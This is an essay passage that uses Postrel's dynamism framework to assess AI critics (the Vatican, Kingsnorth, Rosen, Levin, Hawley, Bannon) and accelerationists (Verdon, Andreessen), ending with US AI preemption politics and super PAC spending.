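The dicasteries begin by praising technology for remedying "countless evils". They object to treating human intelligence as a set of tasks. A person understands the world through a body, a history and relationships with other people, and a machine that produces the same answers has none of these. They also maintain that AI cannot think, which many researchers would dispute, but most of their moral argument does not depend on that claim. For example, a nurse's company matters to a dying patient partly because the nurse will also die one day.

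These critics use the word "technocratic" differently from Postrel. In Catholic teaching, the "technocratic paradigm" is the belief that technology alone can solve every problem, with efficiency as the measure of success. An accelerationist who despises planners could hold that belief, and a planner could reject it.

Postrel could agree with much of what the dicasteries say about technology. They appeal to subsidiarity, the Catholic principle that larger bodies should leave to smaller ones whatever the smaller ones can do for themselves. Users, families, companies and governments would each judge particular uses of AI at their own level, so the call for technology to be "directed to serve the human person" is less technocratic, in Postrel's sense, than it sounds. The dicasteries accept that nobody can always predict a technology's effects, and they want people to respond as those effects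 become clear. They also value many kinds of economic institution rooted in particular places, and fear that handing finance over to digital systems would make these institutions all alike.

They are stricter about some uses:

- No machine should ever choose to kill a person, and governments should prohibit weapons that do.
- Doctors should never delegate decisions about a patient's treatment to AI.
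- Nobody should pass off an AI as a person, least of all to defraud someone.
- Nobody should use AI surveillance to exploit people or restrict their freedom.

The passage about work is the hardest to reconcile with dynamism. Quoting Pope Francis, the dicasteries write that "the goal should not be that technological progress increasingly replaces human work". Employers are free to disagree with this if it is only advice, but a law requiring it would be drastic, since nearly every useful machine, such as the washing machine, replaces some work. The dicasteries call for international attention to jobs and just wages but don't propose such a law.

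Francis's successor, Leo XIV, has made AI one of his main subjects. His first encyclical, a formal letter of Church teaching, is about protecting the human person in the age of AI, as its subtitle states (Leo XIV, *Magnifica Humanitas*, 2026). He signed it on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on industrial labour (Holy See Press Office, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026). Leo XIII regretted that the old craft guilds had disappeared and that nothing had replaced them, but he accepted industrial employment and asked for fair wages and for workers' associations suited to his own time. If Leo XIV means to follow him, he is looking for a new institution to do what an old one did.

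The Vatican's dealings with the industry support this reading. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at the launch of the encyclical, and Church leaders have been meeting technology executives for nearly a decade, according to *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI*, published by the American bishops' conference (USCCB). Leo's criticism can still be severe. In August 2026 he told Catholic legislators that algorithms were creating a new form of domination and that AI threatened the family (Gioino 2026, *Pope Leo XIV on AI's new 'form of domination'*).

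On 2 December, Pope Leo XIV urged Nobel laureates to ensure that AI becomes "an instrument of peace", which suggests that he does not want to abolish it. OSV News' report on the meeting, *Pope Leo XIV urges Nobel laureates* (2026), mentions experts who see a risk of up to 20% that AI could destroy humanity. The dicasteries had said in 2025 that such dangers deserved serious attention, but that malicious people were the more pressing concern.

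### Kingsnorth, Rosen and Levin

Paul Kingsnorth is much closer to being a reactionary. He is an English novelist and former environmental campaigner who converted to Orthodox Christianity and lives in rural Ireland. In *Against the Machine* (2025), he uses "the Machine" to mean the alliance of money, state power and technology that, in his view, uproots people and turns everything into something to measure and sell. He argues that older cultures rested on people, place, prayer and the past, while modern culture rests on science, the self, sex and the screen. He suspects that AI's builders may be summoning a spiritual being as well as making a tool, a claim that readers who don't share his faith have little reason to accept.

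Kingsnorth calls his politics "reactionary radicalism", by which he means the effort to create, defend or restore a moral economy built on those older foundations. That is a reactionary ideal, and it resembles the one in E. F. Schumacher's 1970s bestseller *Small Is Beautiful*, which Postrel described to Kabaservice as a plan to roll back industry and return to small, self-sufficient communities. But Kingsnorth has no programme for making everyone live this way. He advises readers either to leave the Machine's world as far as they can, or to stay and set firm limits, such as refusing to own a smartphone. Postrel's rules allow a village without screens as one more experiment, as long as its residents can leave.

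Christine Rosen, a historian at the American Enterprise Institute, is more interested in old habits than in old societies. In *The Extinction of Experience* (2024), she argues that screens are displacing face-to-face conversation, handwriting, and the daydreaming people used to do while waiting. She recommends some of the scepticism of the Amish, who consider what a device will do to their community before they accept it. Unlike an Amish congregation, which makes rules that bind its members, Rosen mostly asks readers to change their own behaviour.

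Postrel reviewed the book and thought it was terrible. She told Lindsey it had "four contradictions on every page". Her main objection was that bodily life is flourishing. Her neighbourhood is full of Pilates classes, personal trainers, masseurs and nail salons. She expects AI to shift some office work towards jobs where physical presence matters, and musicians at a recent conference told her that audiences would want more and more concerts.

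This is good evidence that people still want to use their bodies. It is much weaker evidence about conversation or idle attention, because nobody on Postrel's street sells those by the hour. Derek Thompson reported in *The Atlantic* in 2025 that the time Americans spend socialising in person had fallen by more than a fifth in two decades. Most of that decline came before chatbots, so AI didn't cause it, but the decline does suggest that Rosen has noticed something real.

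In *For Whom Shall We Build?* (Levin, 2024), the conservative political theorist Yuval Levin agrees with the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's call for Americans to start building again, but thinks Andreessen has the order wrong. Andreessen expects material abundance to lead to more people, while Levin thinks people build for the future only when they care about those who will live in it. He regards falling birth rates as a deeper sign of lost interest in the future than slow technological progress is. His example is the builder in Ecclesiastes who comes to hate his work because a stranger, possibly a fool, will inherit it.

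Levin concludes that families and communities are what a society most needs to build. Building them sometimes requires slowing a technology down, though he calls such times "relatively rare" and doesn't explain how to recognise one. This is a serious gap, because nearly everyone in the AI debate could accept his principle and still disagree about whether now is one of those times. He also blames much of the failure to build on political predictions of catastrophe, which he finds implausible and thinks people use as an excuse. His examples include climate disaster and the end of democracy, but he doesn't mention extinction from AI.

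Levin states a purpose for change but doesn't call on any authority to enforce it. A parent or an engineer can adopt that purpose without stopping anyone else from building for another reason.

### Where conserving ends and reaction begins

Postrel doesn't think that wanting to keep things makes someone a stasist. She told Kabaservice that people want a future that "preserves what they like about the past", and gave the example of traditional Mayan dress in Guatemala. Women there once wore patterns distinctive to their own village. Now they know how women in other villages dress, so they mix styles and combine hand-woven garments with machine-made ones. The result still looks unmistakably Mayan, and the women themselves have worked out which parts of the style matter.

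A government could have protected the old patterns much better by requiring each woman to wear her own village's. But nobody could then have added to the tradition, so it would no longer have been a living one. The example suggests that conserving a practice becomes reactionary when somebody forces it to keep its old form and takes the decision away from the people who practise it.

By this standard, bringing back an old practice needn't be reactionary. A university that returns to handwritten exams because students use AI for their essays is using an old method to solve a new problem, and other universities can try oral exams instead. A newspaper that promises its readers articles written by people is also preserving an old practice.

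The standard is harder to apply when a good depends on nearly everyone taking part. Anybody can refuse to work on Sundays, but people can share a day off with all their friends only if most employers close. Supporters of a Sunday closing law can argue that it protects a choice nobody can make alone. A similar argument could support, for example, a law against employers sending AI-written messages to workers who want to deal with a person. Such a law leans towards stasis because it overrides some people who would have chosen differently, though it does so much less if a town adopts it than if a nation does.

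### The populist right

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, makes all three kinds of claim. At the National Conservatism Conference in September 2025, he attacked transhumanism, the hope of using technology to overcome human limits, as incompatible with the American belief in the worth of ordinary people. He also said that only humans should drive cars and trucks.

His bills mix dynamist and technocratic measures. With the Democrat Dick Durbin, he proposed letting people sue AI developers under product liability law, which is a dynamist way to deal with harm. The GUARD Act, which he introduced with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would forbid companies to offer AI companions to children, a narrow ban covering the people whose free choice counts for least. Another bill with Blumenthal takes an ordinary technocratic approach that most safety advocates would recognise. It would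 require developers to submit their most advanced systems for testing by the Department of Energy, with fines of at least $1 million a day for releasing a system without complying.

The rule about drivers is the most reactionary of these ideas. A trucker who wants to keep his job is defending an interest, as the Luddites were, but a permanent law would keep the whole trade as it is. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year. If driverless trucks were safer, the law would cause avoidable deaths, and it would also prevent American companies from running the trucks to show it.

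Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump who hosts the *War Room* podcast, puts more weight on who holds power. He warns of "techno-feudalism", in which a few technology billionaires rule over digital serfs. In 2025 he campaigned against a proposed ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which the Senate removed from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. Keeping fifty legislatures free to try different rules is a fairly dynamist cause, but Bannon's wider politics are not dynamist. He wants high tariffs and very little immigration, as Pat Buchanan did. Postrel told Kabaservice that reactionary politics had revived on the right in the Trump era.

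| Critic | Restore a past order? | Make change serve a purpose? | Forbid particular uses? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Vatican | No | Human dignity and the common good | Yes, including autonomous weapons |
| Kingsnorth | Yes, by example | A life built on place and prayer | Mostly refuses them himself |
| Rosen | Some old habits | Attention and direct experience | Mostly relies on persuasion |
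| Levin | No | The next generation | Names none |
| Hawley | Would keep driving a human job | Ordinary workers and families | Yes, including AI companions for children |
| Bannon | Yes, on trade and immigration | National and popular control | Yes, superintelligence |

### The Statement on Superintelligence

Bannon's entry in the last column comes from the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. In about thirty words, the signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to last until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". In a short preamble, they accept that AI tools may bring great gains in health and prosperity, then list fears about superintelligence that range from economic obsolescence and lost dignity to human extinction. Signatories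 can therefore differ about which fear is most serious.

Scientific consensus concerns whether people can control a superintelligence, while public buy-in concerns whether they want one. Voters could refuse even a safe superintelligence because they would rather keep doing their own work. The signatories leave open who would impose the prohibition, how anyone would measure the consensus, and whether one country's public could decide for the rest. These omissions made the statement easier to sign, but also make it impossible to say how technocratic the prohibition would be.

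The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who did most to create modern AI, and Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who advised Pope Francis on AI. Bannon also signed, as did the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Their agreement is good evidence that opposition to superintelligence extends well beyond people who dislike technology, since Hinton and Bengio spent their careers developing AI. It also makes a law somewhat more likely, because legislators from either party can point to a signatory their voters trust.

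A political alliance is weak evidence of a shared outlook. Kabaservice recalled from Postrel's book that in the 1990s the conservatives Paul Weyrich and Phyllis Schlafly opposed a world trade agreement alongside Ralph Nader and Gloria Steinem. Postrel told him that opponents of immigration formed similar alliances, with some members thinking that newcomers used too many resources and others disliking their language or culture. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, later purged its opponents of immigration as other left-wing causes became more important to it.

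Postrel inferred a common outlook when Buchanan and Jeremy Rifkin agreed on television, but they gave the same reasons and wanted the same remedy, whereas the statement's signatories have committed themselves only to one sentence. A better way to tell the signatories apart would be to ask what each would do if both conditions were met. Someone worried only about safety would let the developers go ahead, while someone who thinks a machine should never do most of humanity's thinking would still object, even after losing the vote.

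## What accelerationists believe and whether it is dynamist

Accelerationists reject the prohibition that these signatories asked for, and their reasons often sound like Postrel's. They distrust experts and central plans, and they expect people to learn about AI by building it. But the founders of e/acc also believe that physics favours growth and that people should go along with it, which is harder to reconcile with an open future.

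In The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* (2024), Nadia Asparouhova traces e/acc to late-night voice chats on Twitter early in the Covid pandemic. Many participants were engineers at large technology companies who found their employers timid and bureaucratic. One of them, who tweeted as "Beff Jezos", announced the movement in May 2022 and later admitted the announcement was partly a joke. The name is a dig at effective altruism, a movement closely linked to AI safety. Jezos thought many engineers had learned to be ashamed of their work, and he wanted an ideology that made them heroes.

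In December 2023, Forbes revealed that he was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum machine learning at Google. By then he had founded Extropic, a company trying to build AI hardware based on thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy. His co-founder in e/acc, known as Bayeslord, stayed anonymous.

### The argument from thermodynamics

Verdon set out the doctrine in July 2022, as Beff Jezos, in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. The argument goes roughly as follows:

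1. Matter that receives energy from outside can rearrange itself to absorb more of that energy and give off more heat. The physicist Jeremy England calls this dissipative adaptation and thinks it may explain how life began.
2. The universe therefore exponentially favours futures in which matter captures more free energy, meaning energy that can do work, and converts it into entropy.
3. Living things are good at this. A person gives off far more heat than a rock of the same mass, and living things that copy themselves can use still more energy. Evolution is a special case of the same principle.
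4. Intelligence lets living things find new resources much faster than evolution alone would.
5. States and companies are larger organisms made up of people. Capitalism moves resources to the useful ones, so capitalism is itself a form of intelligence.
6. People should follow the "will of the universe" and speed the process up. Intelligence will eventually have to move from living bodies to machines so that it can spread to the stars.

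The second step does most of the work, and it is shaky. Verdon derives it from a "Jarzynski-Crooks fluctuation dissipation theorem", but that name runs together three separate results. The one by Gavin Crooks compares a process with the same process running backwards:

P(forwards) / P(backwards) = e^(ΔS/k)

Here ΔS is the entropy that the process produces and k is a constant of nature. An egg that smashes on the floor produces so much entropy that nobody will ever see one put itself back together. But the formula doesn't predict whether the egg will fall. England extended the reasoning to compare different outcomes, and found that the likelihood of each one also depends on how easily matter can reach it. Forests persist, for example, even though they would release their energy much faster by burning down.

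Even if the universe favours growth, growth isn't necessarily good. According to the forum post *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, accelerationists tend to answer this objection by saying that people who fight the universe will lose. That reply is about what will happen and doesn't show that the outcome would be good. Verdon has a better answer. He thinks consciousness is precious and that a civilisation has to "grow or die", so anyone who values consciousness should want growth. This argument combines a moral claim with a prediction and doesn't depend on the theorem.

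### Land, Andreessen and the techno-capital machine

Verdon credits the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence to Nick Land, an English philosopher who taught at the University of Warwick in the 1990s. Land described capitalism and technology as a single process that drives history and is not directed toward human interests in particular.

Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, borrowed Land's name for this process, the "techno-capital machine", but insisted that it "works for us", whereas Land's process is indifferent to people. Marc Andreessen helped invent the web browser and co-founded a venture capital firm that invests in AI. 404 Media's *Marc Andreesen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder* noted that he had added "e/acc" to his Twitter name by the time he published the manifesto that October. In his version of the process, technology makes goods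 cheaper, which leaves buyers with money to spend on other things. Because human wants never run out, entrepreneurs put more people and machines to work supplying those things, and the cycle repeats without end.

Andreessen wants enormous amounts of intelligence and energy, which the machine runs on. He would raise everyone to the energy use of rich countries and then multiply that by a thousand. He thinks the planet could easily hold 50 billion people.

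He also argues that AI could prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and friendly fire, so any slowdown will cause deaths, which he calls "a form of murder". His point about preventable deaths is serious, and Aguirre concedes that a pause would delay cures. Cancer kills about ten million people a year, so delaying a cure by a year would lead to about ten million deaths. But about eight billion people are alive today, so a one-year delay would, on average, save more of them than it killed if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than an eighth of a percentage point. Nobody can measure the risk that precisely, but leaving it out amounts to assuming that it is zero. Even if people who want a delay because they think it will save lives are mistaken, "murder" is the wrong word for their mistake.

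### The dynamist case for acceleration

Much of e/acc doesn't depend on the physics. Andreessen appeals to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that the knowledge needed to run an economy is scattered among millions of people and no planner could gather it. Postrel's dynamism rests on the same idea. Verdon uses her word "technocratic" in his notes, where he writes that "technocratic control" relies on simple models of a system that is chaotic and only partly visible. Total surveillance wouldn't solve the problem, because officials could still act only on models simple enough for a person to understand. A hierarchy also fails badly if the people at the top become corrupt.

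Verdon defends variety by citing the biologist R. A. Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness among its members. Suppose two AI designs are equally common, and use of one grows by 1% a year and use of the other by 3%. The average growth rate starts at 2% and rises as the faster-growing design takes over. If both grew at 2%, selection could not raise the average. Verdon's notes don't mention the danger that competition will eliminate the variety it depends on. Once the faster-growing design has displaced the other, no variety is left unless competition keeps bringing in new designs.

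He addresses this more directly in an interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*. He wants open models to trail the leading companies closely enough that none of them can capture the market. He worries that a few firms dominate the supply of AI chips, and presents his own company as a way to widen the choice. He also wants a "separation of AI and state", because he fears that the government and the largest companies will form a cartel. He models this dispersal of power on quantum error correction, which spreads information across many parts of a computer so that damage to one part doesn't destroy the information.

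This scheme includes safety. Bayeslord has said that the founders value work on making AI reliable. Verdon told Fridman that whoever deploys an AI should be liable for what it does, and that customers will choose reliable products. He expects private auditors to appear because buyers will want proof of reliability. When Fridman read him a list of proposals from Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others, Verdon objected to making companies spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety, which he found arbitrary, but he did not object to audits or liability. On three of the four questions, Verdon's answers are about as dynamist as anyone's in the debate.

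This is open to Nielsen's objection that markets supply too little protection against dangers to everybody. Liability covers only part of that gap. The forum post *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, which defends Verdon, says his main disagreement with the safety camp is over whether markets will align AI with human interests by themselves. That seems right, and two equally committed dynamists could disagree about this factual question.

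### Does a goal of growth leave the future open?

Verdon and Andreessen both want a particular outcome, more intelligence and more energy, which is normally a stasist trait. But energy is an unusually open-ended goal, since people can use it for almost anything. Andreessen argues that abundance will give people more freedom to choose their religion, politics and way of life. Verdon says he doesn't want to tell anyone how to live, and in a footnote to his notes he imagines an archipelago of "network states" that compete for members under different rules. Postrel's fifth characteristic of dynamist rules describes a similar arrangement.

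Accelerationism is harder to reconcile with dynamism when people freely choose less growth. Suppose most people in a rich country chose smaller families and shorter working weeks, and the country's energy use fell. Postrel could regard that as another experiment. Andreessen lists "de-growth" and "depopulation" among his enemies and attributes them to nihilism, while Verdon sees only two paths, acceleration or a return to the forest. Neither man proposes to forbid small families, but both have decided in advance that some free choices are mistakes, whereas a dynamist is supposed to wait and see how those choices turn out.

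Andreessen is more technocratic about nuclear power. In 1973 Richard Nixon called for a thousand nuclear plants by 2000, and Andreessen writes that Nixon was right. A president's target, with a number and a deadline, has more in common with Clinton and Gore's bridge than with Hayek's ideas. Perhaps Andreessen mainly wants regulators to stop blocking the plants. In that case the right number is however many companies can build and run at a profit, which might be fifty or a thousand.

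### Does inevitability leave room for choice?

Verdon says that physics makes growth more likely but does not guarantee it, so a movement can still help to bring it about. He thinks people who expect a better future are more likely to build it, and he uses the word "hyperstition", associated with Land, for a belief that helps to make itself true. He thinks pessimism works the same way, which is why he set out to spread optimism. He can therefore tell his followers that they have more power over the future than they suppose without contradicting his claim about physics.

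He is less consistent about what anyone can predict. When Fridman asked how likely AI was to kill most people, Verdon declined to give a number. He said that a little uncertainty grows exponentially in a chaotic system, and that people should be humble enough to admit they can't foresee the future in detail. But he also said that the laws of physics favour growth and that people should therefore accelerate. If civilisation is too chaotic for anyone to estimate the chance of disaster, it is hard to see how he can rule out every path except acceleration and the forest. His physics is equally consistent with a future in which machines flourish and people don't.

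Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* (2025) objects that e/acc subordinates human dignity to a technological imperative "framed as inevitable". This objection fits the "will of the universe" better than it fits Andreessen, who quotes the physicist David Deutsch's view that the future is open and that everyone is responsible for it. But Andreessen also defines accelerationism as a deliberate effort to make Ray Kurzweil's "Law of Accelerating Returns" come true. If people have to make this law come true, it is a goal, and they can disagree about it. Buterin disagreed when he proposed d/acc. Verdon counts d/acc among the more serious "forks" of e/acc, using the programmers' term for a rival version of a piece of software.

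### Enemies and critics

Andreessen says his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people. These ideas include existential risk, sustainability, tech ethics, trust and safety, and risk management, and he traces many of them to communism. He believes the people who hold them suffer from *ressentiment*, Nietzsche's word for a festering bitterness that distorts a person's values, and that techno-optimists must help them escape it.

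Attacking ideas is compatible with dynamism, and Postrel herself refers to enemies in the title of her book, *The Future and Its Enemies*. Andreessen also praises free speech and wants people to challenge experts. The problem is that he attributes his opponents' views to resentment, and if a fear of AI is only a symptom of resentment, nobody has to find out whether it is justified. Risk management is an especially odd thing for an engineer to call an enemy, since companies use it to find faults before their customers do.

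The economist Joshua Gans made the best version of this criticism shortly after the manifesto appeared. He argued that technology advances because people are dissatisfied with it. The internet existed for decades before most people could do much with it, because the tools were so clumsy. Andreessen and the others who invented the browser had to notice what frustrated users about the existing technology. If everyone believed the manifesto, technology might advance more slowly, because nobody would complain about the things that needed fixing. Gans also pointed out that markets thrive on differences in preference, so it makes little sense to praise markets and then call people liars for disliking a technology.

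Accelerationists can reply that the technology industry had plenty of pessimists in 2023. Verdon told Fridman that e/acc was meant to restore a balance between constraint and exploration, and that he would probably support AI safety work himself if nobody else were doing it. In Noahpinion's *Thoughts on techno-optimism*, the economics writer Noah Smith endorsed the manifesto, with a few disagreements, as an uncompromising statement that might shake people out of the gloom of the 2010s. This defence accepts Gans's point, because a balance requires both sides. It fits Verdon better than Andreessen, who calls his opponents' beliefs "zombie ideas" that have refused to die.

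### What Postrel made of the manifesto

Andreessen ends with a list of 56 "patron saints" for his readers to study. Postrel is on it, along with Hayek, Land, Beff Jezos and Bayeslord. It also includes Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, the Italian poet who founded the Futurist movement in 1909 and later supported Mussolini. Andreessen also adapts a passage about poetry from Marinetti's manifesto, writing that technology must be "a violent assault on the forces of the unknown".

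Postrel reposted Andreessen's manifesto alongside a response by Jason Kuznicki of TechFreedom, a technology policy group. She called manifestos "more vigorous than rigorous" and said that, like glamour, they inspire people partly by leaving out the difficulties. She objected specifically to the Futurist Marinetti, who had glorified war and called for the destruction of museums that hold the things she loves most. She thought the Futurists were better artists than thinkers, and saw Marinetti as an extreme case of the modernist urge to destroy what came before instead of building on it.

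In Postrel's scheme, people learn by keeping what works as well as by trying new things, as Guatemalan women do with their village dress. Destroying museums, as Marinetti urged, would throw away the results of earlier experiments. Most of Andreessen's manifesto is closer to Postrel's view than to Marinetti's, since he says he admires the technologists of the past and owes something to them. The passage about violence and struggle that he borrows from Marinetti is hard to reconcile with that.

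In an essay that Grossberg quotes in *Who was Prometheus?*, she also objected to Andreessen's use of the Greek myth of Prometheus as a story about the fear of technology. She wrote that Prometheus stole fire to save humanity from Zeus, and that the Greeks honoured him for it. She thought it revealing that even a techno-optimist had got the story backwards.

Neither of Postrel's complaints is about AI policy, and she agrees with much of Andreessen's account of what went wrong. In *Why the Anti-Promethean Backlash?* (2025), she blames complacency, technocratic overreach and "safetyism" for the American turn against large-scale technology around 1970. She also suggests that decades of restricted immigration had left the country with fewer strivers. Her name on the list shows that Andreessen admires her, and her comments show that she opposes some of the same things he does, but neither establishes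 whether he is a dynamist.

### Dynamism without people

In a footnote to her essay on Postrel, Toner suggests that dynamism that doesn't have to involve human agency leads naturally to "e/acc-style entropy-maxxing", or to what Bostrom called a Disneyland with no children. Such a world would be easier to achieve than one in which people still made decisions, but much less appealing.

Postrel's formal definitions do little to rule out an economy without people. Variation, feedback and adaptation could all continue among machines. Competing companies run by AI could operate without a central plan, each pay for the damage it did, and correct one another's mistakes. The answers to all four questions would then be dynamist even if no person took part. The learning that Postrel values could also continue, perhaps faster than it does among people.

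The rest of the book supports Toner's reading. The first of the five rules lets individuals, and groups of individuals, act on their own knowledge, and in 1998 nobody had to specify that these were people. Postrel's examples, such as a hairdresser and his customers or fishers who worked out a rota, are successes because somebody got to live or work in a way they preferred. Her Prometheus is a hero because he loved humankind. So Toner has described the book's purpose correctly, but Postrel took it for granted that human beings would be involved and didn't argue that they should be.

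Verdon would say he isn't leaving people out. He expects them to augment themselves with AI, and thinks the combination will be hard to beat. Fridman raised the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks's argument that natural selection could favour AIs over people. Verdon responded by comparing AI to wolves, which people bred into dogs. He argued that companies run the models customers find useful, so the market selects for AI that serves people.

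That works as long as people are the customers. If AI systems came to own companies and buy mostly from one another, the market would select for whatever was useful to AI systems. Andreessen thinks people will always have work, and therefore money to spend, because of comparative advantage. A lawyer who types faster than any secretary still hires one, since an hour of legal work is worth more than an hour of typing. But the secretary keeps the job only at a wage the lawyer finds worth paying. If a company can make another copy of an AI system for less than it costs to feed a person, the wage it would pay a person might not be enough to live on.

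### Verdon and Andreessen on the four questions

| Question | Verdon | Andreessen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome or process | An open process that should lead to ever more intelligence and energy use, in people or machines | An open process that should lead to abundance for people, with some numerical targets |
| Who decides | Many competing builders, with open models close behind the leaders | Buyers and sellers in free markets |
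| Permission or answering for harm | Liability for whoever deploys an AI, with private audits | No permission; market discipline, with no mention of liability |
| Correction | Rivals, open models and forks of e/acc itself | Rivals and free speech, though he treats safety critics as victims of bad ideas |

Verdon is a more careful dynamist than Andreessen about rules, because he says who should pay when an AI does harm and how customers would know which products to trust. Andreessen mostly relies on buyers to reject bad products. But Andreessen's goals are easier to reconcile with Postrel's views, because the purpose of his accelerationism is still to benefit people.

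Andreessen and Verdon would have to disagree if an economy of machines ever grew faster without people than with them. Andreessen would have to admit that the techno-capital machine had stopped working for us. In his 2022 notes, Verdon declares "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", so by his standard the machines would be a success, at least if they were conscious. He argues that they would be, because intelligence without consciousness would be at an evolutionary disadvantage, but he gives no evidence for this.

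## What accelerationists have supported in government

Accelerationists had little influence in Washington when Andreessen and Verdon set out their principles, but they gained more in 2024. Fast Company's *How Biden's AI policies pushed some Silicon Valley bigwigs toward Trump* reported that Andreessen, Elon Musk and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, had pledged to support Donald Trump. Trump had promised investors a hands-off policy on AI. Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, his partner in the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, said they had discussed the policy with Trump over dinner and "confirmed all this", according to Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*. After the election, David Sacks, another venture investor, became Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency.

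These investors had complained for years about how governments treated technology, and some of them could now help set technology policy. They didn't always agree with one another, and few of them used the name e/acc. Verdon seems to have played little part.

### Open models, licences and building permits

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, are the accelerationist cause that fits dynamism best. In November 2024, Andreessen and Horowitz signed a statement with Microsoft's leaders that defended open-source AI and asked governments to regulate the misuse of AI instead of its development. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which Sacks helped produce in July 2025, encouraged developers to release open models. Dean Ball was the plan's main drafter on the White House staff, as Ezra Klein noted when interviewing him in *Why the Pentagon Wants to Destroy Anthropic*.

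Andreessen Horowitz has a financial interest in open models, since many of the start-ups it invests in build on models that somebody else trained. That helps explain the firm's enthusiasm, but its position is still dynamist, because thousands of people can find uses and faults that an open model's makers missed, without asking permission. The classification is doubtful only on correction, because a developer can publish a better version but can't recall the copies of a dangerous one.

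Opposition to licensing is dynamist almost by definition, but accelerationists have opposed other kinds of regulation too. Andreessen Horowitz campaigned in 2024 against California's SB 1047, although the final bill didn't require a licence. Brian Chau, an accelerationist writer, also opposed it from the start. But he was uneasy when Anthropic gave the amended bill half-hearted support and a tweet attacking the company went viral. *E/acc Cancel Culture?*, an article in his newsletter From the New World, compared the reaction to a purity spiral, in which people gain status by persecuting someone and may end up with a scapegoat. This is a good dynamist worry, because a movement that punishes dissenters soon loses the people who would criticise it.

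The Action Plan also promised faster permits for data centres and the power plants that supply them. Postrel has long complained about the hearings and lawsuits that stop people from building, so she would probably welcome most of this. But Trump's executive order of the same day favoured the largest builders. It made data centres eligible for federal loans, grants and tax incentives if their sponsors committed at least $500 million or if they needed more than 100 megawatts of new power. Public money for one kind of very large building is closer to an industrial plan than to a dynamist rule such as faster permits for everyone.

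*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026. Postrel prefers elections to hearings, so accelerationists can't dismiss these results as a veto by activists. They can reply that each vote binds only one place and that a company may build somewhere else. But the same argument applies to state AI laws, so anyone who makes it will have trouble explaining why Washington should override them.

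### One national rule or fifty

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill. Sacks supported the moratorium, and Bannon fought it. Anthropic also repeatedly opposed it, as Fortune (2025) reported, and senators removed it in July.

In November, Republicans were again circulating similar language, according to Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). In December, Trump signed an order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. California had the most to lose because it had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025). The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, has contested every attempt since then. Broadband Breakfast's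 *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports the group's position that neither a president nor an agency can erase a state's law.

Supporters argue that one national rule is simpler than fifty state rules. They say a model is the same product in Ohio and Oregon, a start-up can't afford lawyers for every state, and the strictest state in effect sets the rules for everybody. A dynamist should take this argument seriously, because Postrel wants a general framework with competing rules inside it, and a federal law could supply that framework.

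The moratorium on state AI laws proposed in 2025 would have left general laws against fraud or discrimination in force, so it fits the dynamist preference for letting people try things without asking permission first. But Congress would have decided for every state at once, and for ten years no state could have shown the others whether a particular AI law worked or was a mistake.

An override limited to laws on AI development is easier to defend, because a Californian law on how to train a model affects people everywhere, while a law on whether Californian landlords may screen tenants with AI mostly affects Californians. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed an override that would lapse after three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). It would freeze state laws on AI development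 and require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Its time limit and narrower subject make it more dynamist than the moratorium.

Supporters of an override have also had to offer more in return for it. Stan (2026) reports in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* that the White House offered that same month to support online safety laws and federal age verification in exchange, which dismayed free speech groups. By September three senators, the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, were negotiating a bill that would override state laws and require developers to design against catastrophic risks. The government could also block the release of a model it judged unsafe, though the company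 could appeal to a federal court, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Accelerationists who wanted an override to escape fifty state regulators would then face a federal regulator that could block new models.

### Leading the Future

The main campaign for a national rule is Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums. It wants light regulation that overrides state laws, and it began in August 2025 with about $100 million. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $25 million each, Stan reports, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among the largest donors.

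A rival network called Public First wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million, and that Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on condition that the money not be spent on elections.

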